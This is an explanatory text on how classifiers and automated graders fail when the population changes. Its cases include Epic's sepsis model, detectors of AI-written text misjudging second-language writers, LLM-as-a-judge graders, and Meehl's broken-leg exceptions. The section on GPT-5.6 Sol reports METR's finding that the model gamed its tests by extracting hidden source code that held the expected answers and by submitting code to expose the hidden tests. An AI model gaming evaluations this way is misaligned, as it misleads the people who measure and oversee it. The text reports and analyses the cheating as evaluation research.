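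Corrections can also do harm when they assume the wrong kind of shift. In the bottom row of the table, machines wrote 2% of the essays, but the classifier flags 26.3% of all the essays. A dean who assumed that only the base rate had changed would put 26.3% into the formula above and conclude that machines had written 25% of the essays.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Its source population came from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals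 then adopted the model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of those stays. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the threshold they tested, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

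The change of population may not fully explain why the model worked in three health systems and failed in a fourth, because the two tests also measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the difference in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute, IHPI. Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes and dated its start to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought Epic had built a model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which he considered much less useful to them.

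Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Raising the threshold would have reduced alerts, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of cases, would have missed more, and its AUC would have stayed at 0.63.

Later studies make it possible to separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the hospital. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on the same 198,494 encounters under different definitions of sepsis, using data from the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition behind Medicare's quality reports, 0.89 under the one most researchers use and 0.85 under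 the one for public health surveillance. When they kept the researchers' definition but counted only predictions made before a clinician first ordered a lactate test, a common step when someone suspects sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. So a large part of the gap at Michigan could have come from a change in what the researchers measured.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, instead applied one definition in four US health systems. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so performance also depended heavily on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites a wider range across earlier studies, from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*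 covered five of Epic's models, including this one, and found that their AUCs in outside tests varied widely and were lower than Epic had reported. With this much variation, even a good average AUC would not reliably predict how well a model performs at a particular hospital.

Epic released the second version in 2022. Hospitals can tune it on their own past patients, and all four systems in the 2026 study had done so. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold in each system at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

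| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold score | Specificity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, so its ranking of patients held up at almost every site. The thresholds did not carry over. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. The table also shows a base-rate effect. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but its alerts there were right less often than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer. With Oregon's sepsis rate and the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right.

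Predictive values from different populations are therefore a bad way to compare classifiers. At one threshold in Dutta and colleagues' study, the new model detected 82% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% for the original model at Michigan. The new model's alerts were correct slightly less often, 11% of the time compared with 12%, but sepsis was less than half as common in the population it was tested on.

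The same studies contain examples of covariate and measurement shift. In Massachusetts the model's AUC was 0.95 among patients whom triage nurses had classed as less urgent and 0.74 among those who needed immediate care. Sepsis is easier to pick out among patients with minor complaints than among patients who are all very ill, so a hospital with sicker patients should expect a lower AUC even if nothing is wrong with the model. Measurement differs because hospitals vary in how fast they run a complete blood count, and Epic advises them to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no count is available. For this reason, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, so Michigan's AUC of 0.82 leaves out patients who had no reliable score before sepsis began.

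Every hospital had tuned the second version, so the researchers could not assess the version that Epic ships. Their results support Epic's method of building a model from a hospital's own records, but they don't show that a fixed model transfers. The hospitals were also already acting on the alerts. Since the definition of sepsis depends partly on whether clinicians order cultures and antibiotics, an alert could have prompted orders that helped a patient meet the definition. Sepsis rates didn't change after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians, and they still found an AUC of 0.89 under the same general definition. In their data the AUC was also nearly the same in large academic hospitals (0.88), community hospitals (0.90) and small rural-type "critical access" hospitals (0.89), although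 the sepsis rate fell from 3.9% to 0.9%. The model had been trained on patients from the whole system, so these were not new populations, but the result is close to what a pure base-rate shift would produce.

### Detectors of machine-written text and second-language writers

The college with second-language students is an invented example of a problem that researchers have measured. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on two sets of human-written essays. One was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 of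 the 91 were flagged by at least one.

Liang and colleagues traced the errors to perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict the words of a text. Machine-written text tends to be predictable, and many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. But writers with a small vocabulary also produce predictable text. To test this explanation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The share flagged fell from 61% to 12%, even though a machine had now reworded the essays. When they asked ChatGPT to simplify the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

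If those rates held at a college where machines wrote 20% of the essays, at most 29% of flags on the second-language essays would be correct, even if the detectors caught every machine-written essay. At the American false-flag rate, the limit would be 83%. This is a concept shift, and none of the corrections that work without local labels would repair it.

The study was small, and most of its detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model that was already old in 2023. The two groups of writers also differed in age, country and task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing in a second language. The experiment with rewritten essays is better evidence of that effect, because it changed the wording of the same essays.

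According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector, answered that it found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words. If that is right, a college could avoid most of the problem by not running the detector on short texts. But this is a vendor's finding about its own product, and *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a later test, also from 2026, in which sixteen detectors, taken together, labelled English learners' essays as machine-written more often than other essays. The paper also suggests a different cause: learners often write under strict conditions, such as exams with a set format, which might make anyone's prose look more like a machine's. A college would want to know which explanation is right, because a detector that mislabels exam writing would mislabel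 its native speakers' exams too.

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that even detectors trained on labelled examples mostly respond to how typical a text is. It concludes that the signal they use to detect machine text is therefore tied to the one that makes them misjudge some human writers, so developers can't simply train the bias out.

Results were more mixed in the largest recent test, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026). It used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, obtained from a professional editing service, each with its edited version. Those from 2018 to 2022 were almost certainly written by humans, because ChatGPT did not exist for nearly all of that time. Across thirteen detectors at their standard settings, the share of original manuscripts wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%. RoBERTa, a trained detector, flagged 93%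 and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities that different language models give to a text, flagged almost none, and three others flagged fewer than 1%.

So several detectors did not make the mistake for which Liang and colleagues' study became known, on writers of the kind most at risk. These were fixed classifiers that nobody had tuned on the manuscripts, which makes them a better example of successful transfer than Epic's second model. But the result covers only half of what a college needs. The test of false flags used no machine-written manuscripts, and a detector that never flagged anything would have done perfectly on it. For the same reason, it can't show whether the worst detectors had lost their ranking or merely had a threshold that was wrong for academic prose. And because there were no native writers for comparison, a 93% error rate may have little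 to do with second-language writing. (One of the three authors works for the editing service, though it is hard to see how that would have favoured one detector over another.)

Editing didn't have a consistent effect either. After a native speaker polished the manuscripts, the false-flag rate fell from 17% to 8% for a detector called MAGE but rose from 25% to 32% for another, Fast-DetectGPT. "Second-language writing" is therefore too broad a description of the shift, because the same change in wording can lower a student's risk of a false flag with one detector and raise it with another.

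Some detectors are bad at recognising human writing of any kind. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of a study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text, in genres such as blogs, news and restaurant reviews. Pangram, a commercial detector, made almost no errors. Jabarian and Imas found that it was the only one that could keep false flags to 0.5% of human texts without losing accuracy. A rate that low would make a large difference where machine-written essays are rare. If 2% of essays were machine-written and a detector caught 90% of them, 79% of its flags would be right at a 0.5% rate of false flags, compared with 27% at the essay classifier's 5% rate.

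Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors in 2026 and also found few false flags. The human texts were 495 passages that 99 authors wrote before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them and Originality.ai flagged 19, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. Even if the passages were independent, a detector that flagged none of the 495 could have a true false-flag rate of about 0.6%. The authors wrote blogs, fiction and scientific papers, so a college can't assume the same rate for language learners' essays.

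The machine-written texts in a new population can also differ. In Epoch's test, the three detectors missed at most 0.7% of texts that a language model had written from a simple prompt, but they missed far more when the model had samples of an author's style to imitate. Similarly, Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that the detection rate for ChatGPT's admission essays fell from 100% to 13% after ChatGPT was asked to rewrite them in literary language. A detector's sensitivity therefore depends on what students do to avoid detection, and they may do more once they know that their college uses a detector. The running example assumes 90% sensitivity in every population, which is probably too high.

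### Untested here, or known to fail here

A reviewer who objects that a classifier "isn't validated for these students" could mean that nobody has measured its errors on them, or that somebody has and the errors were bad. People often confuse the two, but only the second is direct evidence against using the classifier on these students.

How concerning an untested population is depends on the likely kind of shift. A university that differs from the first only in its base rate can calculate nearly everything it needs from the original validation, even without one of its own. An engineering school with many lab reports can do the same if the original data included enough of them. A college whose students write plain prose for reasons unrelated to machines has specific grounds to expect errors, and Liang and colleagues' results greatly strengthen those grounds. But it still has no measurement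 of its own classifier, and Park and colleagues' results vary so widely that it can infer little about one detector from a figure for another, even on the same manuscripts.

Evidence that a classifier failed also applies only to the version, threshold and outcome that were tested. The original Epic sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Its successor had an AUC of 0.82 there in 2024 and 2025, under a different definition of sepsis. A Michigan doctor who still ignored the alerts because of the 2021 study would be relying on evidence about a model the hospital had replaced.

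A bad result also does not show that people would do better. At Michigan the original model missed most of the sepsis cases, but it identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time. It raised about 38 alerts for each of these patients. A hospital might reasonably decide that this was too many, but it would be weighing the staff's time against cases that the staff had missed.

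*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2025 study in which five annotators who used language models every day made only one error when identifying machine-written text among 300 English non-fiction articles, and did better than most detectors. Few teachers have that much practice, and the study tested articles rather than learners' essays. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* notes anecdotal evidence that people, like detectors, may mistake autistic writers' style for a machine's, so teachers who don't use a detector could still accuse some of the same students.

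## Automated graders applied to new AI models and new kinds of answer

Companies that build AI models test each new one on thousands of questions and often use another large language model (LLM) to mark the answers. The grader receives written instructions, the question, the answer and usually a list of criteria or a reference answer. It returns a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two answers. Researchers call this method "LLM-as-a-judge". It is cheap enough to use on every answer, while human experts usually have time for only a sample.

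### How people validate a grader

Open-ended answers rarely have a later outcome to check a grade against, as predictions of rearrest do. Researchers therefore ask people to label a sample of answers and measure how well the grader agrees with them. Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, did this for a grader based on GPT-5, which scored how well other models explained cultural norms. Three trained annotators rated 400 answers from ten models. The grader's scores had correlations of 0.72 to 0.81 with theirs. On whether an answer was simply correct, its kappa with the annotators was 0.79. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

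kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each pass 80% of answers at random will agree 68% of the time, but their kappa is 0. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.82, so the grader agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other.

That is a good result for the ten models taken together. But 400 answers is only 40 per model, and the grader could mark one model badly without changing the average much. Vo and Koyejo also examined the 78 answers on which the grader and the annotators disagreed most. About a quarter of these involved confusing an answer's length with its coherence. A new model that writes longer answers than the original ten could get the wrong marks for that reason alone.

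A grader's population is the set of answers it marks, so each new model under test is a new target population. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They trained graders to pick the right answer to a maths problem from a pair, one right and one wrong, written by the same model. The older models in the study solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a given attempt, and the newer ones 42% to 50%. Across three base models and three training methods, every grader trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers.

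Part of the reason may be that stronger models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any grader to spot. But training on the newer answers consistently improved the results, so the mismatch between populations mattered too. Graders trained on newer answers also worked well on older ones, but a company testing its latest model needs a grader trained on older answers to work on newer ones, which is harder. These were small, specially trained graders, so a large general-purpose model might lose less performance.

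### Safety graders near chance

Safety testers try to get a model to produce harmful responses and use graders to count how often they succeed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders with 6,642 human labels. The responses came from four models whose weights anyone can download. Researchers gave these models 100 harmful requests, sometimes directly and sometimes with prompts altered to get past their refusals. People rated each response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

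Earlier validation studies had reported high agreement between safety graders and people, but in this audit the graders performed close to chance. The researchers balanced part of the data so that half the responses were harmful and guessing would be right 50% of the time. One grader's accuracy on responses to direct requests ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on which model wrote them. Another grader's AUC on a single model's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on how the testers had prompted the model. With an AUC that low, a better threshold would not have solved the problem.

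However, people labelled only responses that a fifth automated grader had flagged as harmful, and they judged 1,437 of these, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper gives the percentages the wrong way round, but it also states that the lowest ratings were the most common, which fits the 22% figure.) Labelling only flagged responses excluded nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. If 90% of all responses were refusals, a grader that labelled 99% of those correctly but only 55% of the rest would still be about 95% accurate overall. The earlier results and the audit could therefore both be right, and the audit doesn't show that these graders are near chance on everything a model writes.

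The hard cases still matter, because testers calculate success rates from flagged responses. In one comparison, the method that made the most attempts at each request appeared to be the most successful. After the researchers multiplied each success rate by the share of flags that were right, it came last. It had given the grader thousands of chances to make a mistake. (This correction is incomplete, because it doesn't add back any harmful responses that the grader missed.)

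Combining several graders did not solve the problem either. On some kinds of request, nearly all the graders agreed but were consistently wrong. A tester who relies on agreement between graders instead of human labels could miss errors the graders share.

### A legal grader that passed on human work only

Human labels are unreliable where experts disagree. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 23 people marked 15 German law exams. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer were on average 6.47 points apart. Because no grader can match every marker when they differ that much, Nagl and colleagues asked whether their automated grader could replace one of the human reviewers.

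The grader, based on GPT-5.4-mini, marked written solutions to legal cases on ten criteria, for a total of up to 100 points. The researchers chose three solutions to each of 15 cases: one by a person working alone, one by a person using AI, and one by an AI system. Three of five expert reviewers marked each solution blind. The person who had set the case also marked the solutions, but not blind. One version of the replacement test uses the case-setter's mark as the standard. The grader passes if it comes at least as close to that standard as the reviewer does, for at least half of the reviewers.

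The grader matched or beat three of the five reviewers on solutions by people, with or without AI help, but none of them on solutions by AI systems. Its correlation with the reviewers' marks was also lower on the AI systems' solutions, at 0.64 compared with 0.76. Nagl and colleagues tried five other models as graders, and all of them did worse on these solutions too.

The failed test is weaker evidence against the grader than it looks. The grader counts as matching a reviewer only when the result is statistically significant, and there were half as many AI-written solutions as human ones. Each reviewer marked about nine AI-written solutions on average, so even a grader as good as the reviewers could easily have failed. The pass on human work is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the share of reviewers matched runs from 15% to 95%. The test therefore does not establish that the grader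 can stand in for a reviewer on AI-written solutions. The lower correlation and the similar drop for all six graders are better reasons to think the grader is less accurate on those solutions.

This matters because the benchmark's main purpose is to rank 12 AI systems by the grader's marks. All six graders put the systems in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.92 with the main grader. This supports the ranking only to the extent that the six graders don't make the same mistakes, and the safety graders sometimes did.

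### Essay graders that change

A validation result can also stop applying when the grader changes, even if the answers stay the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 2,377 student essays, including 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which were marked out of 1,000. On average, the most lenient model gave these essays 30 points more than the human markers did, and the most severe gave them 189 points fewer, a difference of 219 points between the two models.

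All 12 models had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting 100 points from every essay's mark leaves the correlation unchanged, so a school that chose a grader by its correlation would not know how harsh it was. In the English part of the study, two trained people marked each essay, and their averages differed by only about 1% of the scale. The models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale.

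Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same companies. The average mark changed in every pair, by between 19 and 133 points. The largest change was a drop, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. If a school had switched between those two in the middle of the year, its students would have appeared to get much worse. Rewording the marking instructions considerably changed how the models ranked by severity in English, but not in Portuguese. A validation result therefore applies only to the version of the grader and the instructions that were tested.

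A school can partly correct a grader's severity with anchor essays, which people have already marked. It measures the grader's average error on these and subtracts it from all other marks. This reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160 with 100 anchor essays, and to 167 with only ten. At a pass mark of 600, one severe grader wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterward it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

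A single correction falls short partly because a grader may not be equally severe on good and bad essays. In two of the four English sets, the models were harsher on better essays. In another they were harsher on weaker essays, and in the remaining set they showed neither pattern.

Anchor essays also help people notice when a grader has changed. Sunkavalli simulated a school that marks the same 20 essays with the old and new versions. The school detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. It needed about 100 essays to detect the 19-point change reliably.

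Sunkavalli planned the severity and version comparisons before collecting the data but added the anchor-essay tests later. The human marks for the Portuguese essays came from practice websites that don't identify their markers, so the figures for wrong passes and fails are only as reliable as those marks.

### Correcting a pass rate for the grader's errors

Testers often want to know what share of a model's answers are correct, without needing a reliable verdict on each one. They can then correct for the grader's errors with the formula from the previous section for estimating how many essays machines had written. For a grader, sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and specificity the share of incorrect answers that it fails. The formula works because the observed pass rate includes both correct answers that the grader rightly passed and incorrect ones that it wrongly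 passed:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction for language-model graders and traces it to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on screening tests.

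Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 passes 62% of a model's answers. If its specificity is 0.8, the true rate of correct answers is 0.42 ÷ 0.7, or 60%. If its specificity is only 0.6, the true rate is 0.22 ÷ 0.5, or 44%. Two models could both score 62% even though one is right 60% of the time and the other 44%, because the grader passes a larger share of the weaker model's wrong answers.

The correction works only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new answers as on the human-labelled sample used to measure them. It therefore corrects for a change in the share of correct answers (a base-rate shift) but not for a change in what wrong answers look like. Lee and colleagues show that several other popular corrections become biased even when only the share of correct answers changes. They also acknowledge that answer length, answer style or prompt type could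 affect the grader's error rates and so make their own method inaccurate. If length affects the error rates, testers can measure them separately for short and long answers, but only if they know that length matters.

The estimate is also uncertain because the error rates used to calculate it are uncertain. If testers had measured the sensitivity of 0.9 on 100 correct answers and the specificity of 0.8 on 100 incorrect ones, Lee and colleagues' method would put the true rate at 60%, plus or minus about 7 points. Having the grader mark more answers would not narrow that range. The estimate becomes useless as the grader's accuracy approaches chance. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.55, the denominator would be 0.1, and a one-point error in the observed rate would move the estimate by ten points.

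Testers who must label answers from every new model to measure the grader's error rates could instead use those labels to estimate the model's pass rate directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when adding the grader gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case. None of seven graders met the general condition on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people vote for the better of two answers, though one did on an easier benchmark. Testers reduce labelling the most when they label answers once and reuse the measured error rates for many models, but those rates are then most likely to be out of date.

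### GPT-5.6 Sol and passes by cheating

For programming tasks, the grader is often a set of automated tests that the code must pass. These tests are consistent, but a model may pass them without solving the problem.

The research organisation METR (2026) estimates the 50% time horizon of AI models. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for it. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Elsewhere, it submitted code that would reveal the hidden tests.

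The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it far ahead of both.

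Counting a cheated attempt as a success is hard to defend if the aim is to measure whether a model can do the work. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding cheated attempts would be reasonable if the model had cheated at random, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

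Each time METR counted a cheating pass as a failure, it made a case override, based on a fact that the automatic score left out. It then went further and declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement of the model's abilities, which amounts to suspending the test for this model. METR still had to reach a judgment about the risk. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so METR's alternative to its own test was less independent than the test would have been. (OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, but METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

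### SWE-bench Verified and correct answers that fail

Automated tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a widely used benchmark of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model sees a description of the problem and the existing code, but not the tests its solution must pass. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

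OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

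The engineers reviewed only problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. Flaws in that many problems would have mattered less when models failed most of the benchmark. But a model that scores 81% fails only about 95 problems, and flawed tests could account for most of those. Although the tests had not changed since 2024, they had become much less informative for comparing newer models.

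Some passes had become misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail that the tests required but the description did not state, and that detail came from the software's later release notes. OpenAI also found that all the models it probed from three companies could reproduce original solutions or specific wording from some of the problems. The models had evidently seen these during training, so a higher score could reflect better memory of the benchmark rather than better programming.

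OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. Its engineers had checked the tests rather than individual models' answers. This is often more efficient, because one bad test can give the wrong result for every model that attempts the problem. But a human review of the benchmark in 2024 had missed dozens of flawed problems, even though three experts independently checked each problem for these kinds of flaw.

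OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark and found that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken, some because of overly strict tests, according to NeuronFeed.

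## Exceptions to a valid rule

When METR refused to count a pass by GPT-5.6 Sol as a success, it had evidence that the model had extracted hidden source code. Reviewers who override a classifier in a single case often have weaker grounds. They believe that this patient or student is different, and sometimes they are right. Paul Meehl's broken-leg case is the standard example of an exception an expert should make.

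### The broken leg and the patient Jones

In Recht's retelling of an example from Meehl's 1954 book, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A clinician who knows about the leg would lower the probability to almost zero. The table leaves out broken legs because they are rare. Its makers could add them, but Dawes, Faust and Meehl pointed out in 1989 that the range of events that might intervene is infinite.

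Meehl returned to the broken-leg case in 1957, in *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, and gave four reasons why it is unlike most of the exceptions clinicians want to make. A broken leg is an objective fact that any two observers would agree on. Its effect is nearly certain, based on a huge number of cases. It doesn't interact with other factors, so it keeps people at home whether they are shy or sociable. And the prediction doesn't depend on a doubtful theory.

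He contrasted this with the case of a patient called Jones, who has a 0.75 chance of a particular outcome according to a formula. The clinic's staff disagree because of a psychological theory about him. Another clinic might not accept the theory or see its signs in Jones. Even if the theory is right, the effect it describes may depend on other facts about him, and the staff have probably seen few patients whose cases would test it.

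The staff may feel that they have seen many exceptions. Bishop and Trout (2005), in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, describe a 1967 experiment by Chapman and Chapman that shows why this feeling is poor evidence. Some clinicians made diagnoses from patients' drawings of people, believing, for example, that paranoid patients drew large eyes. The researchers paired 45 drawings with six diagnoses at random and showed each pair to psychology students for 30 seconds. The students reported links between drawings and diagnoses that weren't in the data, and these were virtually the same links that clinicians claimed to have found in their patients.

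A teacher who watched a student write a flagged essay by hand has something close to a broken-leg exception, while one who thinks the essay "doesn't sound like him" is in the same position as Jones's staff.

Meehl added that a sociologist in a strange culture, who had seen people at the movies with their legs in casts, would lose confidence that a broken leg keeps someone from going. We trust the exception because of what we know about broken legs where we live, so knowledge of exceptions is specific to a population, as a formula's weights are. For instance, at a college where students memorise prepared answers for exams, watching a student write an essay by hand would give a teacher much weaker evidence that the student composed it. A reviewer who starts using the classifier on a new population may have to learn that population's exceptions.

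### When a new fact is enough

Meehl's standard is too strict as a matter of probability. Few real exceptions are as clear as his broken-leg example, and a reviewer who waited for one that clear would leave many of the classifier's mistakes in place. A weaker fact justifies an exception if the chance of the outcome, *given both the score and the new fact*, falls on the other side of the decision threshold. Meehl's four features are still useful because they indicate when a reviewer's estimate of that chance deserves trust.

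For the new fact, the calculation is:

new odds = odds from the score × (share of successes who have the fact ÷ share of failures who have it)

A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. To bring Jones's chance of success below 50%, the staff need a fact that is more than three times as common among people with his score who fail as among people with his score who succeed. The professor's odds are 9 to 1, so the fact about him must be more than nine times as common on the Fridays when he stays at home as on the Fridays when he goes out, and a broken leg easily meets that condition.

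The threshold depends on the harm each error does:

threshold = harm of a false flag ÷ (harm of a false flag + harm of a missed case)

If a college considers a false accusation as bad as a missed machine-written essay, it should accuse a student only when the probability that the essay is machine-written is above 50%. If it considers a false accusation four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. At the first university in the running example, about 82% of flags were right, which is odds of 4.5 to 1. To bring the probability for a flagged essay below 50%, a teacher needs a fact more than 4.5 times as common among wrongly flagged essays as among rightly flagged ones. To bring it below 80%, she needs one only about 1.1 times as common. With the 80% threshold, she can therefore decline to accuse on fairly weak evidence, though the same evidence would not justify concluding that the student wrote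 the essay.

Reviewers go wrong when they consider the fact without the score. Suppose that 100 patients share some trait of Jones's. Of these, 80 have low scores, and 26 of those succeed. The other 20 have Jones's score, and 14 of those succeed, so a patient with both the trait and the score has a 70% chance. A reviewer who considered only the trait would put Jones's chance at 40%, below even odds. The trait is a bad sign mostly because it usually comes with a low score, which Jones doesn't have.

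### How many exceptions there can be

Even a reviewer who cannot calculate these odds can check whether they are making too many exceptions. Out of 100 patients with Jones's score, 25 fail. Suppose the staff pick out a group of exceptions in which only 40% succeed. Then 60% of the group fail, and since there are only 25 failures to go round, the group can contain at most 25 ÷ 0.6, or about 42 patients. In general, if a share *p* of a class succeed, a subclass with the lower success rate *r* can make up at most this share of it:

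(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

To reach this limit, every patient outside the subclass would have to succeed, which is unlikely. If the others succeed at a rate *t*, the subclass makes up exactly (*t* − *p*) ÷ (*t* − *r*) of the class. With *p* = 0.75, this gives:

| Success rate among the exceptions | Largest possible share | Share if 85% of the others succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 40% | 42% | 22% |
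| 10% | 28% | 13% |
| 0% | 25% | 12% |

Exceptions as clear as a broken leg must therefore be fairly rare among patients like Jones. If the staff declare six in ten of these patients exceptions, they can't be right that the exceptions, as a group, are more likely to fail than to succeed. Declaring fewer exceptions is little evidence that the staff are right, however, because they may have picked the wrong patients.

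The limit also assumes that 75% of the class succeed, a rate measured only in the source population. At the hypothetical college where students write plainer prose, only 180 of 380 flags were right. The limit there for exceptions with a 50% rate exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. A reviewer who finds too many exceptions may be imagining them, or may be working in a population where the classifier's original success rate no longer holds, and cannot tell which from the count alone.

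### Abandoning a successful rule

The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout think people should hardly ever depart from a well-tested formula. In *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* (Bishop and Trout, 2002), they note that experts who may override a formula find more exceptions, or "broken legs", than there really are, and they blame overconfidence. Feeling certain is a poor test of whether a case is a real exception. In an experiment they cite, people judged which cause of death was most frequent and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and only 85% to 90% of the time when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1.

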